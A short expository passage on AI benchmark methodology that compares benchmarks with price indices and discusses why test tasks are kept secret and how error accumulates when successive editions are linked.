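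A benchmark also differs from a price index in its need for secrecy. AI vendors gain from doing well on the exact tasks in a benchmark, whereas a bakery has no reason to lower the price of one loaf to influence the inflation figures. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training on a benchmark's general format can raise scores even without exposure to its questions. The evaluator therefore has to hide the tasks and publish only the categories, weights and linking results. Outsiders can then check the arithmetic but not the quality of the new tasks.

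Errors also build up as an evaluator links successive editions. If each conversion is about as uncertain as the one in the example, a comparison across four refreshes could be 24% too low or 32% too high. An index with half-yearly editions, like the AI Safety Index, would go through four refreshes in two years. An evaluator can limit the error by running the same few open models on every edition and comparing distant editions directly. After some years those models may fail so many of the newer prompts that they no longer resemble the systems people use, so the evaluator will need to phase in replacements while the old models are still informative.
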